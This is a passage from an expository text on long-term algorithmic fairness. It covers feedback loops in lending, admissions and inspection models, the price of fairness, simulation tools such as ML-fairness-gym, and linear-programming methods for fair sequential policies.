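In Zhang and colleagues' model, an unqualified person who is refused always has some chance of becoming qualified. In *Dynamic fairness*, Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019) analyse a model without that guarantee. An institution has a fixed number of places and gives them to the people with the highest scores, who by definition are the ones who will succeed. Its decisions are perfectly accurate, so they satisfy equality of opportunity. It also applies the same threshold to everyone and does not use group membership.

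A group's mean score $\mu$ loses a fixed fraction $\lambda$ each round and gains in proportion to the group's acceptance rate:

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\mu_t + \beta \cdot \text{acceptance rate}$$

In their example there are 50 places, 100 people in a protected group and 200 others, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 5$. If the protected group starts with a mean of 1.5 and the others with 1.75, the institution accepts 13.7% of the protected group and 18.2% of the others, and the means become 1.43 and 1.78. The gap grows from 0.25 to 0.35, so the acceptance rates differ even more in the next round. In the long run the protected group's mean falls to 0 and it gets no places, while the others' mean settles at 2.5. This happens however small the initial lead is.

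Under demographic parity, both groups have an acceptance rate of 50/300 and their mean scores both converge to 5/3. At that point the best 50 people overall are also the best within each group, so the decisions are perfectly accurate again. The total score is 500 in both outcomes (200 × 2.5 or 300 × 5/3), because a place adds the same amount no matter who gets it.

Equality of opportunity changes nothing here because the institution, like the myopic bank in the two-state example, already accepts everyone who will succeed. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the bank makes mistakes, and the criterion changes how they are distributed between the two groups.

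Demographic parity works so well in this model because acceptance always helps and both groups respond to it in the same way. If acceptance weakened later qualification, demographic parity could widen the gap, as Zhang and colleagues prove. Paaßen and colleagues say their model is not necessarily realistic and is meant to show that such contexts exist.

### The price of fairness

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, examine what long-term fairness costs the bank. They use the score model of Liu and colleagues. A policy is fair if the groups' mean scores after the decisions differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. The price of fairness is the share of its profit that the bank gives up to comply, in the worst case:

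$$\text{PoF} = \max_I \left(1 - \frac{\text{Fair-OPT}(I)}{\text{OPT}(I)}\right)$$

Here $I$ is a particular population with its payoffs, $\text{OPT}(I)$ is the highest profit the bank can make from it, and $\text{Fair-OPT}(I)$ is the highest profit it can make with a fair policy. A price of 0 means that the best fair policy earns as much as the best policy overall, and a price of 1 means that it earns no profit.

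Jabbari and Wang sort applicants into four categories by the expected effects of a loan. The last column shows these categories for the earlier example, where the bank breaks even at 0.8 and the borrower at 2/3.

| Category | Bank | Borrower's score | Repayment probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable and improving | gains | rises | 0.8 or more |
| Extractive candidates | gains | falls | none |
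| Investment candidates | loses | rises | 2/3 to 0.8 |
| Unprofitable and degrading | loses | falls | below 2/3 |

In a single round, the fairness constraint can cost the bank nearly all its profit. Suppose that everybody in A is certain to repay and would gain one point from a loan, while the bank would only break even on loans to B, which would raise scores there by almost nothing. The groups start with nearly equal mean scores. Each loan to A widens the gap, and the bank cannot close it by lending to B. If the largest gap allowed is 0.05 points, the bank can lend to only about 5% of A and loses about 95% of its profit.

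The same can happen when the groups are almost identical. Suppose that 99% of each group are unprofitable and degrading, so the bank never lends to them, and that the remaining 1% differ as before. All of the bank's profit comes from that 1% of A. Lending to all of them would raise A's mean by just 0.01 points, so with a tolerance of 0.001 points the bank can lend to only a tenth of them and loses 90% of its profit. A tolerance of 0.01 would cost it almost nothing. The bank loses much of its profit only if the tolerance is small compared with the share of people who differ.

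### Investment over many rounds

With more rounds, the bank can close the gap by raising scores in B. The investment policy that Jabbari and Wang study lends to everybody, in both groups, whose score a loan would raise on average. The bank loses money on the investment candidates at first, but their scores drift upwards until they reach the maximum, where they are as profitable as anyone. Because the losses occur only in the early rounds, they shrink as a share of total profit as the number of rounds grows. If they add up to 20 rounds' worth of profit, they cost the bank 20% of its profit over 100 rounds and 2% over 1,000.

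Like the far-sighted bank in the two-state example, a patient bank would choose this policy even without a fairness rule. But Jabbari and Wang's result depends on adding up profits without discounting them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 20 rounds account for 88% of the value of a constant stream of profit, so early losses would weigh heavily however long the bank stayed in business.

Their proofs also have to account for bad luck, since a default can push a promising borrower into the group that the bank never serves. One theorem assumes that defaults are very rare among the people the policy selects, and that each success cuts the chance of failure to a third or less. In the table above, by contrast, investment candidates default up to a third of the time. Another theorem lets each person take many loans before their score changes. For a gain of 2 points, a loss of 14 and a horizon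 of 100 rounds, it requires about 370 loans per person between updates.

People in the unprofitable and degrading category never get a loan, so their scores never change. Under the theorems, the outcome is fair only if the tolerance is large enough to allow for these unchanged scores. The proofs also leave out the possibility that one group has more such people than the other. Suppose 10% of A and 40% of B are in this category with a score of 30, and everyone else starts at 90. The group means are 84 and 66, a gap of 18 points. Once everyone else reaches the maximum of 100, the means are 93 and 72, so the investment policy has widened the gap to 21 points.

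Jabbari and Wang tested the theory on synthetic scores and on the same credit data as earlier researchers. In a single round, the loss from requiring fairness fell to zero at a tighter tolerance on the synthetic scores than on the credit scores. For the long run, they simulated one million people over 100 rounds and compared the investment policy with a myopic policy, a threshold policy that allowed a small gap in means, and a policy that forced the expected gap to zero in every round. The investment policy reduced the gap and earned the highest total profit, even though the simulated repayment probabilities violated the assumption that each success cuts the probability of failure to a third.

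This is weak evidence for the theorems, because the theory assumes that extractive loans do not exist and the baseline's payoffs allow them. A repaid loan earns the bank 2 and a default costs it 2, while the borrower's score rises by 2 or falls by 14. The bank therefore breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.5 and the borrower at 0.875. Someone at group B's starting mean of 70 repays with probability 0.7, so on average a loan earns the bank 0.8 and lowers the borrower's score by 2.8 points.

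### Parity that comes and goes

An equilibrium describes averages, as if each group were very large, but chance also matters in a small group. The model in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* isolates the effect of chance by making two groups identical. People are either high or low types, and a college has places for a fixed share of the population, less than half. It admits high types first and fills any remaining places with low types. Within each type, it admits both groups at the same rate. Graduates become high types with probability $p$. Rejected high types stay high with a smaller probability, and rejected low types stay low. The next generation inherits these types.

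The researchers prove that this system has a single fixed point, at which the share of high types in both groups equals the college's capacity times $p$. With places for 30% of the population and $p = 0.9$, that share is 27%. At the fixed point, the college admits all high types, so the only high types in the next generation are the graduates who succeeded.

Parity holds only on average. By chance, one group sometimes has more high types and wins more places. The gap then shrinks until chance produces another. With places for 10% of the population and about 10 people in each group, one group can have all the high types at some point within 100 generations. With about 100 people per group, the largest gap is still around half of the maximum possible. For very large groups the swings almost disappear, so they matter more for promotions in a firm or a handful of fellowships than for a national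 university system.

Gaps also last longer when college is more effective. In the example with $p = 0.9$, a small gap shrinks by about 14% per generation on average and halves in about five generations. With $p = 0.99$, it takes about 48 generations to halve, because nearly everyone who gets in stays a high type and the leading group keeps its places.

A small change to the model makes the gap permanent. Suppose people the college rejects have a slightly better chance of becoming or staying high types if their group is ahead, for example because they know more successful people. Identical groups then separate by chance and stay apart. In the example, if rejected high types otherwise always become low, a bonus of 15 percentage points for the leading group is enough for the trailing group to lose all its high types and all its places.

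In their simulation, the researchers replaced the two types with continuous ability scores and followed 500 people per group over 500 generations. Without the bonus, each group got about half of the places in the long run. When rejected members of the leading group received an average bonus of 0.06, compared with 1.0 from attending college, that group took about 60% of the places. With bonuses of 0.24 or more, its share often exceeded 70%.

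### Assumptions behind the proofs

These results rely on several assumptions that a real lender or college may break:

- One number describes each applicant. Zhang and colleagues can handle many features, but only by reducing them to a probability of being qualified, which they assume the bank knows perfectly. A real bank has to estimate it from selective labels.
- The decision-maker uses a threshold, usually a separate one for each group. The legal doubts about separate thresholds apply here too, as does the problem that repayment rates in the credit data do not always rise with the score.
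- Everybody applies in every round. In some of Palit and colleagues' simulations, the disadvantaged group stopped applying. The share of women who received loans peaked at 5–7% and then fell to between 1.8% and 5%, depending on the bank's objective.
- Group averages are enough to judge the outcome. Palit and colleagues found that a policy can come close to parity between groups while lending repeatedly to the same wealthy people in each. In some runs, 15–26% of each group never received a loan.
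- The dynamics are known and do not change. Zhang and colleagues write that their transition probabilities can be extremely hard to measure, and a recession or a new training scheme would alter them. An error here can reverse the conclusion, since demographic parity narrows the gap if acceptance strengthens later qualification and widens it if acceptance weakens it.

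## The case for simulation

Each of these assumptions helps make a proof possible, but a simulation can do without it. The programmer can give applicants several features, make the bank estimate repayment from its own loan records, and let people stop applying. For instance, *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, simulates applicants who may give up on a lender after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how their peers fare.

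In *Fairness is not Static*, D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) observe that most research on fairness has dealt with static settings. They find this understandable, because machine learning researchers usually work with fixed data sets, and long-term effects do not fit that framework, since each decision changes the data that come next. They therefore propose simulation as a key tool for studying fairness. Srinivasan adds that simulation has proved effective in many fields for systems that are difficult to analyse in closed form, that is, with a formula that gives the answer directly. One such field is system dynamics, whose practitioners have simulated companies and cities since the 1950s.

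### What makes the mathematics hard

One difficulty for proofs is that the state is a whole distribution. With two groups and ten bands of credit scores, it takes 18 numbers to describe the population, and the bank's thresholds may depend on all of them. The proofs in the previous sections avoid this by following the population through a single update or by tracking one number per group. Williams and Kolter (2019) keep a continuous range of repayment probabilities but assume that they follow a Beta distribution, which has two parameters. Lending with a threshold tends to break this assumption, because it changes the scores of people above the threshold but not the scores of people below it.

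A bank that learns also retrains on data that its own decisions have shaped. In the lending demonstration that accompanies D'Amour and colleagues' software, the bank lends to everybody for the first 200 steps, then uses the results to find the most accurate threshold. Suppose 20 of those borrowers are in one score band, where each person repays with probability 0.55. The chance that fewer than half of them repay is 25%. A bank that judged the band on these results alone would then stop lending to it and would get no new data to correct the mistake. To predict what this bank will do, an analyst has to track its records as well as the population.

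Chance events can also build on one another. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a coin whose bias changes as people toss it. Each head makes heads more likely on the next toss, and each tail makes heads less likely. If the coin starts fair and every toss shifts the probability of heads by one percentage point, that probability still averages 50% after 50 tosses, but its standard deviation is about 12 points, so one coin could easily be at 38% and another at 62%. Borrowers are in a similar position if repaying one loan makes them more likely to repay the next. Henzinger and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate a group's future mean score exactly from its starting value, because it depends on loans and repayments that have not happened yet.

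Finally, thresholds make the dynamics jump. Zhang and colleagues' proof that an equilibrium exists assumes that thresholds vary continuously with the groups' qualification rates. But suppose a bank loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, and 30% of a group have the same score. If the bank's estimate of their chance of repaying falls from 50.1% to 49.9%, it refuses them all, and the group's approval rate drops by 30 percentage points in one round.

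A computer can handle all of this without much difficulty. It can store the 18 numbers and the bank's records, draw the repayments at random, apply whatever threshold results, and then repeat this for the next applicant.

### How ML-fairness-gym works

D'Amour and colleagues released their software as ML-fairness-gym. It builds on OpenAI Gym, a standard framework for testing reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. The "environment" is the simulated world and the "agent" is the decision-maker. One step of the lending environment goes as follows:

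1. The environment draws an applicant at random from the population.
2. It gives the bank an observation, which consists of the applicant's credit score and group.
3. The bank chooses an action, to lend or to refuse.
4. If the bank lends, the environment decides at random whether the applicant repays, with a probability that depends on the score. Repayment raises the score and default lowers it.
5. The next applicant comes from this slightly changed population.

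In the version that Henzinger and colleagues describe, a repayment or default moves the applicant's score by one point, which moves the mean of a 1,000-person group by a thousandth of a point. A policy therefore takes many steps to have a visible effect. At the end of the run, the simulation calculates one or more metrics from the whole history, such as the number of loans to each group or the gap between the groups' scores.

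*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, describes these environments as Markov decision processes. In the lending environment, the state includes each group's score distribution and the current applicant's hidden willingness to repay, and steps 4 and 5 are the transition function. The bank sees only part of the state, as in Zhang and colleagues' partially observed model. The reward comes from outside the environment. According to ML-fairness-gym's *FAQ*, an environment has no goal of its own, and the agent's designer chooses what the agent should optimise. The software's designers also left judgements of fairness to the user, who picks the metrics.

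A metric can use parts of the simulated state that the bank never sees, such as whether a refused applicant would have repaid. This avoids the problem of selective labels, at least inside the simulation, and lets a researcher calculate the true positive rate for all applicants. The researcher can also test, at any point in a run, what would have happened if the bank had chosen differently.

A simulation's results depend on random draws, so a single run proves little. The user sets a "seed", a number that fixes the draws, and anybody with the same settings and seed can reproduce the run exactly. Repeating the simulation with different seeds shows how much the results vary by chance. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024) used ten seeds with five evaluation runs each and reported 95% confidence intervals for every outcome.

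### Lending: more loans and lower scores

D'Amour and colleagues simulated many rounds of a lending model that Liu and colleagues had analysed for only one. Group 2 started with lower credit scores than group 1. The researchers compared a bank that maximised immediate profit with one that did so while also satisfying equality of opportunity between the groups in every round.

The equal-opportunity bank sometimes set a lower threshold for group 2 than the profit-maximising bank did. As a result, group 2 received significantly more loans, but more of its members defaulted, and the credit gap between the groups grew wider than under the profit-maximising bank. Srinivasan notes that one could argue group 2 was better or worse off, depending on whether welfare is measured by loans or credit scores.

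The number of loans and the group's total credit score disagree because they treat defaults differently. Suppose the constraint leads the bank to make 100 extra loans to people who repay with probability 0.4, and a borrower's score rises one point after repayment and falls one point after default. About 40 people gain a point and 60 lose one, so the number of loans rises by 100 while the group's total score falls by about 20. Counting loans treats a default as just as good as a repayment. The total score leaves out the benefit people get from using the money, so a bank that refused all 100 applicants would do better on this measure than one that lent to them.

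The payoffs help to explain why the extra loans did harm. In Liu and colleagues' credit experiment, some loans that lost the bank money still helped the borrower. In the software's lending demonstration, a default costs the bank as much as a repaid loan earns. If scores also rise and fall by equal amounts, the bank and the borrower both break even at a repayment probability of 0.5. Loans that lose the bank money then cannot raise the borrower's expected score, except at the bottom of the scale, where a default cannot lower the score further.

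Later runs of the environment have given mixed results. Henzinger and colleagues ran the same two kinds of bank with three different initial gaps between the groups, and found that the profit-maximising bank's policy became fairer in the long run, judged by the difference in mean scores. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues found the reverse in runs of 10,000 steps:

| Outcome | Profit-maximising bank | Equal-opportunity bank |
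|---|---|---|
| Credit gap at the end | 3.08 | 2.71 |
| Loans to people who would repay, advantaged group | 92% | 83% |
| Loans to people who would repay, disadvantaged group | 32% | 73% |
| Bank's total return | 3,671 | 3,794 |

Here the equal-opportunity bank did better for the disadvantaged group on both measures. It also earned slightly more, although the confidence intervals for the two returns overlap. In a second version, repayment also depended on a hidden trait labeled conscientiousness. The credit gap was again smaller under the equal-opportunity bank, at 2.24 against 2.56, and this time its return was higher by more than the margin of error.

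D'Amour and colleagues measured the gap by comparing the groups' average repayment probabilities, while Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues compared the full distributions of scores. The floor on scores could also matter in a long run. People at the lowest score can't fall any further, so a bank that keeps lending to them may eventually raise their scores, whereas a bank that refuses them leaves them there. This is a guess, but running the same simulation with a lower floor could test it.

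*Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* makes the more basic criticism that D'Amour and colleagues apply static fairness criteria to a long-term setting without asking whether the long term requires something different. That paper instead defines long-term fairness as a condition on the state of the population. D'Amour and colleagues gave this criticism some support when they found that a static criterion can fail over time even by its own measure.

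### Equal in each year but not over both

The equal-opportunity bank equalises true positive rates in every round, but D'Amour and colleagues found that this does not equalise them over the whole simulation. Srinivasan calls this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data.

Suppose that in year 1 each group has 100 people who would repay a loan, and the bank lends to half of them. In year 2, group 1 still has 100 such people but group 2 has 300, and the bank lends to 90% of them in each group.

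| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1: loans / people who would repay | 50 / 100 | 50 / 100 |
| Year 2: loans / people who would repay | 90 / 100 | 270 / 300 |
| Both years: loans / people who would repay | 140 / 200 | 320 / 400 |
| True positive rate over both years | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The bank satisfies equality of opportunity in each year, and yet there is a gap of ten percentage points over the two years. The overall rate is a weighted average of the yearly rates, in which the weight of each year is the share of the group's qualified applicants who apply in that year:

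$$\text{TPR}_{\text{overall}} = \sum_t \frac{n_t}{\sum_s n_s}\,\text{TPR}_t$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of qualified applicants from the group in year $t$. The weights are 1/2 and 1/2 for group 1, and 1/4 and 3/4 for group 2. Group 2 has the higher overall rate because a larger share of its qualified applicants applied in the year the bank was generous. If the bank had been generous in year 1 and strict in year 2, with the same numbers of applicants, the overall rates would have been 0.70 for group 1 and 0.60 for group 2.

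The gap disappears if the bank's rate stays the same from year to year, or if both groups' qualified applicants are spread over the years in the same proportions. Neither is likely with a feedback loop, because the number of people who would repay in year 2 depends on who got loans in year 1, and the bank adjusts its thresholds as scores change. The bank could close the overall gap, but in the example it would have to cut group 2's rate in year 2 from 90% to 77% while leaving group 1's at 90%, which would violate equality of opportunity in that year.

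The effect can be as large in a simulation as in this invented case. In Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' runs, the equal-opportunity bank's true positive rates over all 10,000 steps were 0.83 for one group and 0.73 for the other. Errors in the bank's estimates may explain some of this gap, but it is far smaller than the 0.60 gap under the profit-maximising bank.

### College admissions: paying for a higher score

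In the second environment, a college admits applicants based on a test score, which applicants can pay to raise. For example, they might take a test preparation course that improves their score without making them better prepared for college. The model comes from work such as *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018), in which the college commits to a published rule and applicants then decide whether to pay. The same improvement costs the disadvantaged group more.

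Suppose an applicant succeeds at college if their true score is at least 60, and everybody values a place at 10. Raising a score by one point costs 1 in the advantaged group and 2 in the disadvantaged group. Advantaged applicants will therefore raise their scores by up to 10 points, and disadvantaged applicants by up to 5.

| Published threshold | Advantaged applicants who get in | Disadvantaged applicants who get in | What a true score of 60 has to pay |
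|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | true score of 50 or more | true score of 55 or more | nothing in either group |
| 65 | 55 or more | 60 or more | 5 if advantaged, 10 if disadvantaged |
| 70 | 60 or more | 65 or more | 10 if advantaged, too much if disadvantaged |

A college that ignores manipulation sets the threshold at 60 and admits many people who will fail, especially from the advantaged group. A "robust" college anticipates the payments. If it knows the costs, it can learn a rule nearly as accurate as the best rule on honest scores. In the example, it would use thresholds of 70 for advantaged applicants and 65 for disadvantaged ones. If it must use one threshold and most applicants are advantaged, it chooses 70 and rejects every disadvantaged applicant with a true score between 60 and 65, all of whom would have succeeded.

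This problem can also affect colleges that do not set out to be robust. D'Amour and colleagues compared training on a single round with training over many, and varied the noise in the relation between honest scores and success. They concluded that practitioners who face manipulation should consider the fairness of robust rules even if they do not intend to use one.

Repeated retraining can create a disparity that an analysis of the first year alone would miss. Suppose a college starts with an admission threshold of 60, nearly all applicants are advantaged, and true scores are evenly spread. Everybody with a true score between 50 and 60 buys a score of exactly 60. Nearly all the students admitted with a 60 fail, so the college raises the threshold to 61 at the end of the year. The next year, people with true scores from 51 to 61 buy a 61, and nine in ten of them fail. The college keeps raising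 the threshold until half of the students who only just get in succeed, which happens at 65. The college has never modelled manipulation, but a disadvantaged applicant with a true score of 60 now has to pay twice as much for a place as an advantaged applicant with the same score. In the first year, disadvantaged applicants with true scores of 60 or more got in for free.

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues made the environment more sequential by giving applicants a limited budget, which runs down over 1,000 steps. They measured "social burden", the average cost to a group's members of getting in. A college that trained an ordinary classifier for accuracy admitted all the advantaged applicants who would have succeeded but only 53% of the disadvantaged ones, with social burdens of 1.32 for the advantaged group and 1.45 for the disadvantaged group. A college that used a standard reinforcement learning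 method with the same goal admitted 22% of the disadvantaged applicants who would have succeeded, and their group's burden was 1.83. The two colleges earned almost the same total reward, 195 and 194, so someone comparing only total reward would have little reason to prefer either.

### Attention allocation: inspectors find incidents where they look

The third environment has several sites where incidents occur and an agency with too few inspectors to find them all. Henzinger and colleagues mention child services and pest control as applications, and the same model can describe police patrols. The number of incidents $X_k$ at site $k$ is random, with an average rate $r_k$. If the agency sends $a_k$ inspectors there, they discover

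$$\min(a_k, X_k)$$

incidents, because each inspector can deal with one. The agency never learns about the rest.

This can hide unfairness from the agency completely. Suppose there are five incidents a day at each of two sites, and the agency happens to send four inspectors to site A and two to site B. They find four incidents at A and two at B. If the agency then allocates inspectors in proportion to the incidents it has found, it will send four and two again every day. Its data will appear to confirm that A has twice as many incidents. In a simulator, researchers can use the true numbers to calculate that the agency discovers 80% of incidents at A and 40% at B.

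Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, had already dealt with part of this problem mathematically. Their fairness criterion requires the probability of discovery to be the same at every site. In policing, for example, a person who commits a crime must be equally likely to be arrested in any district. They proved that their learning algorithm overcomes the feedback loop in the data, and tested it on crime records from Philadelphia. D'Amour and colleagues measure unfairness by the largest gap in discovery probability between any two sites. Their environment adds a second feedback loop, because sending more inspectors to a site also reduces incidents there in the next step.

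With both loops, the result of a fairness check can depend on the day it is run. Suppose an agency has four inspectors and two sites, A and B, where incidents follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for random events that occur at a given average rate. The rate at A is 8 divided by one more than the number of inspectors there the day before, and the rate at B is 4 divided by the same quantity for B. The agency knows these rates and each day assigns its inspectors to maximize the expected total number of incidents they find.

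| | Odd days | Even days |
|---|---|---|
| Average incidents at A and B | 2.67 and 1.33 | 2 and 2 |
| Inspectors at A and B | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Share of incidents discovered at A | 82% | 73% |
| Share of incidents discovered at B | 55% | 73% |

On odd days A has more incidents, so the agency sends three inspectors there. This lowers A's rate to 2 while B's rises to 2, so on even days the agency divides its inspectors equally. A's rate then rises again, and the cycle repeats. An auditor would find a gap of 26 points on an odd day and none on an even day. Over the two days, the agency discovers 78% of incidents at A and 66% at B.

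The cycle arises because inspectors come in whole numbers, so a small change in the rates can move one of them from one site to the other. If the agency could divide its inspectors' time freely, an equilibrium might exist and an analyst might find it. The analyst can run the simulation without knowing beforehand which case applies. In the policing case study of *FairSense*, simulations indicated that improving the discovery rate outside the supposed hot spots was important for long-term fairness, which suggested a possible remedy.

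ML-fairness-gym includes a fourth environment, in which a health agency allocates vaccines during an epidemic. Researchers can use it to study fairness between communities in a social network, where vaccinating one person also protects others.

### Several decision-makers

All of these environments have a single decision-maker, but a borrower's prospects usually depend on more than one. *MAFE* (Lazri, Nakra and colleagues, 2025) presents three environments in which several decision-makers act on the same population. In the loan environment, one approves applications, another controls when approved applicants receive their money, and a third adjusts repayment terms. In the health environment, an insurer sets premiums, a hospital allocates beds and a central planner invests in hospitals, public health and insurance subsidies. In the education environment, the four decision-makers are a university's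 admissions office, its budget office, an employer and a central planner.

Simulation can locate inequalities that a check on one decision would miss. If a lender approves both groups at the same rate but one group waits longer for its money, approvals look fair even though the borrowers are treated unequally. Lazri and colleagues therefore track gaps in waiting times and default rates as well as in approvals.

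They also designed the environments with the aggregation problem in mind, so each one reports raw counts at every step, such as deaths and population, instead of a rate. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 people in a region die in the first year and 150 out of 3,000 in the second. The average of the yearly death rates is 3%, but the rate over both years combined is 4%. A researcher can calculate both figures from the counts, but only the first from the yearly rates.

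Lazri and colleagues simulate more realistic populations than ML-fairness-gym does. They draw people's characteristics from real data on loans, health and education, and use regressions to estimate how these characteristics relate to outcomes. They then slightly amplify the relationships to create controlled differences between groups, so they partly choose how much inequality there is at the start of a run. Other simulators add realism in different ways. In Palit and colleagues' simulator, for example, the bank's rules change how applicants behave.

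### Why one run is not an explanation

Researchers who work with proofs can object that a simulation run shows what happened under one group of settings but not why. In the lending simulations, for example, equality of opportunity widened the credit gap in some runs and narrowed it in others, but the runs do not show which assumption made the difference. Zhang and colleagues' theorem shows that, in their model, the difference depends on whether acceptance strengthens or weakens later qualification.

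The usual reply is that researchers can repeat the run with different settings. The ML-fairness-gym paper recommends this because a policy that works well under some settings and starting conditions may work out very differently under others. If a researcher changes only the floor on credit scores and the effect of equality of opportunity on the gap reverses, then the floor helps explain the result in that model. No bank could run this experiment on its customers, because it requires giving the two policies being compared the same population and the same random draws. *FairSense* automates the process by running many combinations of settings and estimating how much each setting matters.

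Writing down assumptions about cause and effect before running a simulation also helps. *Causal Modeling for Fairness In Dynamical Systems* (2020) proposes doing this with diagrams in which arrows show which quantities influence others, for example from a loan decision to repayment and from repayment to the next credit score. A researcher can then remove or change one arrow at a time and see how this affects the result.

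A simulation with ten settings and five possible values for each has almost ten million combinations, so researchers usually have to sample them and may miss a narrow range in which a policy does harm. Repeated runs also test only the things that the programmer thought to vary. If nobody included the possibility that refused applicants turn to more expensive lenders, no number of runs will reveal its effect. The project's page on its *Environments* calls them stylised toy examples and warns that good performance in one is not sufficient to certify a system for real-world use.

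## The case for solving for a policy that stays fair

A bank with a model of how its applicants change can specify what should be equal over time and compute the most profitable policy that meets this condition, rather than only check rules already proposed. In the models of the previous sections, demographic parity and equality of opportunity helped the worse-off group under some dynamics and harmed it under others, because both criteria constrain the decisions but not the later outcomes. A constraint on the long-term outcome avoids this problem, as long as the model is right. The bank also learns from the computation whether any policy can satisfy the constraint and, if so, how much profit it would give up.

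### Fairness as a constraint in a linear programme

*Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2021), the published version of *Fairness with Dynamics*, adapts fairness criteria to MDPs and gives algorithms for finding fair policies. If the bank knows the dynamics and there are finitely many states, it can find the best fair policy with a linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Standard software solves such programmes quickly, even with thousands of unknowns.

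The obvious unknowns are the policy's probabilities, such as the chance of a loan in state L. These don't work, because profit is not a weighted sum of them. Raising the chance of a loan in L also changes how many people are still in L later. The programme instead uses the discounted share of time that a group spends in each combination of state $s$ and action $a$:

$$\lambda_{s,a} = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

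The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, somebody who gets a loan in every round has a discounted total of 10 loans, so a share of 0.4 corresponds to a discounted total of 4.

Not every set of shares is possible. People can only be in a state if they started there or moved there, which gives one flow constraint for each state $s'$ and each group:

$$\sum_a \lambda_{s',a} = (1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}\lambda_{s,a}\,P_{s,a,s'}$$

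Here $\mu_0(s')$ is the share of the group that starts in $s'$. The left side is the time spent in $s'$, and the right side adds up the arrivals. Let $p_g$ be group $g$'s share of applicants, $R_{s,a}$ the bank's reward and $\rho_{s,a}$ the individual's reward, for example 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. The bank then solves

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \sum_g p_g \sum_{s,a}\lambda^g_{s,a}R_{s,a} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Big|\sum_{s,a}\lambda^A_{s,a}\rho_{s,a} - \sum_{s,a}\lambda^B_{s,a}\rho_{s,a}\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

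and to the flow constraints. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference allowed between the groups' average returns. Once the software has found the shares, the policy follows from them. The chance of action $a$ in state $s$ is $\lambda_{s,a}$ divided by the total time in $s$.

### The two-state bank under a parity constraint

The two-state lending example has eight unknowns, one for each combination of group, state and action. When a loan moves a person from L to H with probability $q = 0.5$, the far-sighted bank gives everybody 10 discounted loans even without the fairness constraint, so adding it changes nothing. At $q = 0.05$ the unconstrained bank refuses everyone in L, and the better-off group A gets 8 loans per person while group B gets 4, so the constraint does change the policy. The table gives the programme's solutions when the groups are equal in size.

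| Largest gap allowed, in discounted loans | Loans per person in A | Loans per person in B | Chance of a loan in L, group B | Profit per person in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0% | 4.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 26% | 3.24 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 58% | 2.48 |

Each extra loan to group B costs the bank 0.38 on average, because most of these loans go to people in L and only some go to people who have reached H. The bank still earns 8 per person in A.

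The 58% is the probability that the bank approves a person in L from group B in any round. The bank never approves anyone in L from group A. Two people with the same standing can therefore get different answers, because of their group or by chance. An unconstrained MDP always has a best policy that doesn't randomize, but a constraint on averages can make randomizing necessary.

Parity holds over the whole period but not in each round. Group B's approval rate starts at 75%, compared with 80% for group A, and overtakes group A's in the ninth round as more people reach H. The policy never changes, whereas the bank in the first section had to keep adjusting its approval rates to maintain parity in every round. Deng and colleagues study that stricter requirement and give learning algorithms for it, with guarantees for problems that have finitely many states.

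The bank can also close the gap by treating group A worse. Each loan it refuses to someone in H costs it 1. If A makes up less than about 27% of applicants, refusing these loans costs less overall than lending to people in L, and the programme's solution cuts A's loans from 8 to 4 without benefiting anyone in B. Wen and colleagues' constraint on the difference between returns permits this outcome. A minimum return for each group would rule it out, and the programme could include this constraint because it also applies to a weighted sum of the unknowns.

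Wen and colleagues' approach also applies when the bank has to learn the dynamics. Yin and colleagues describe the method as "explore-then-commit", in which the bank first tries actions to learn the dynamics and then settles on a policy. They note that it works with finite sets of states and actions and does not extend to continuous ones.

### Choosing where the population settles

Discounting gives early rounds the most weight, so a policy can satisfy the constraint above and still leave the groups far apart in the end. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, constrain the end state instead. They look for a fixed policy that leads the population to a fair distribution from any starting point.

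Under a fixed policy $\pi$, a person in group $s$ with score $x$ has a fixed chance of having score $k$ in the next round:

$$P^s_\pi(x,k) = \sum_d \pi_s(d \mid x)\,\sum_y \ell_s(y \mid x)\,g_s(k \mid x,d,y)$$

Here $\pi_s$ is the probability of decision $d$, $\ell_s$ the probability of outcome $y$ (repayment or default), and $g_s$ the probability that the score then becomes $k$. The scores form a Markov chain. A distribution $\mu^s$ is stationary if the next round leaves it unchanged ($\mu^s = \mu^s P^s_\pi$).

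If a chain has finitely many states and is irreducible and aperiodic, the population approaches the same stationary distribution wherever it starts. Irreducible means that a person can eventually get from any state to any other. Aperiodic means that the chain has no fixed cycles, such as everybody switching between L and H every round.

The two-state example is not irreducible. Under the myopic bank nobody moves between states, so the initial shares of 80% and 40% in H never change. Suppose that 10% of the people in H fall back to L each round, with or without a loan, and that the bank lends to everyone, with $q = 0.5$. Then 83% of each group ends up in H, whatever the initial shares. The gap between the groups falls from 40 points to 16 after one round and 6.4 after two.

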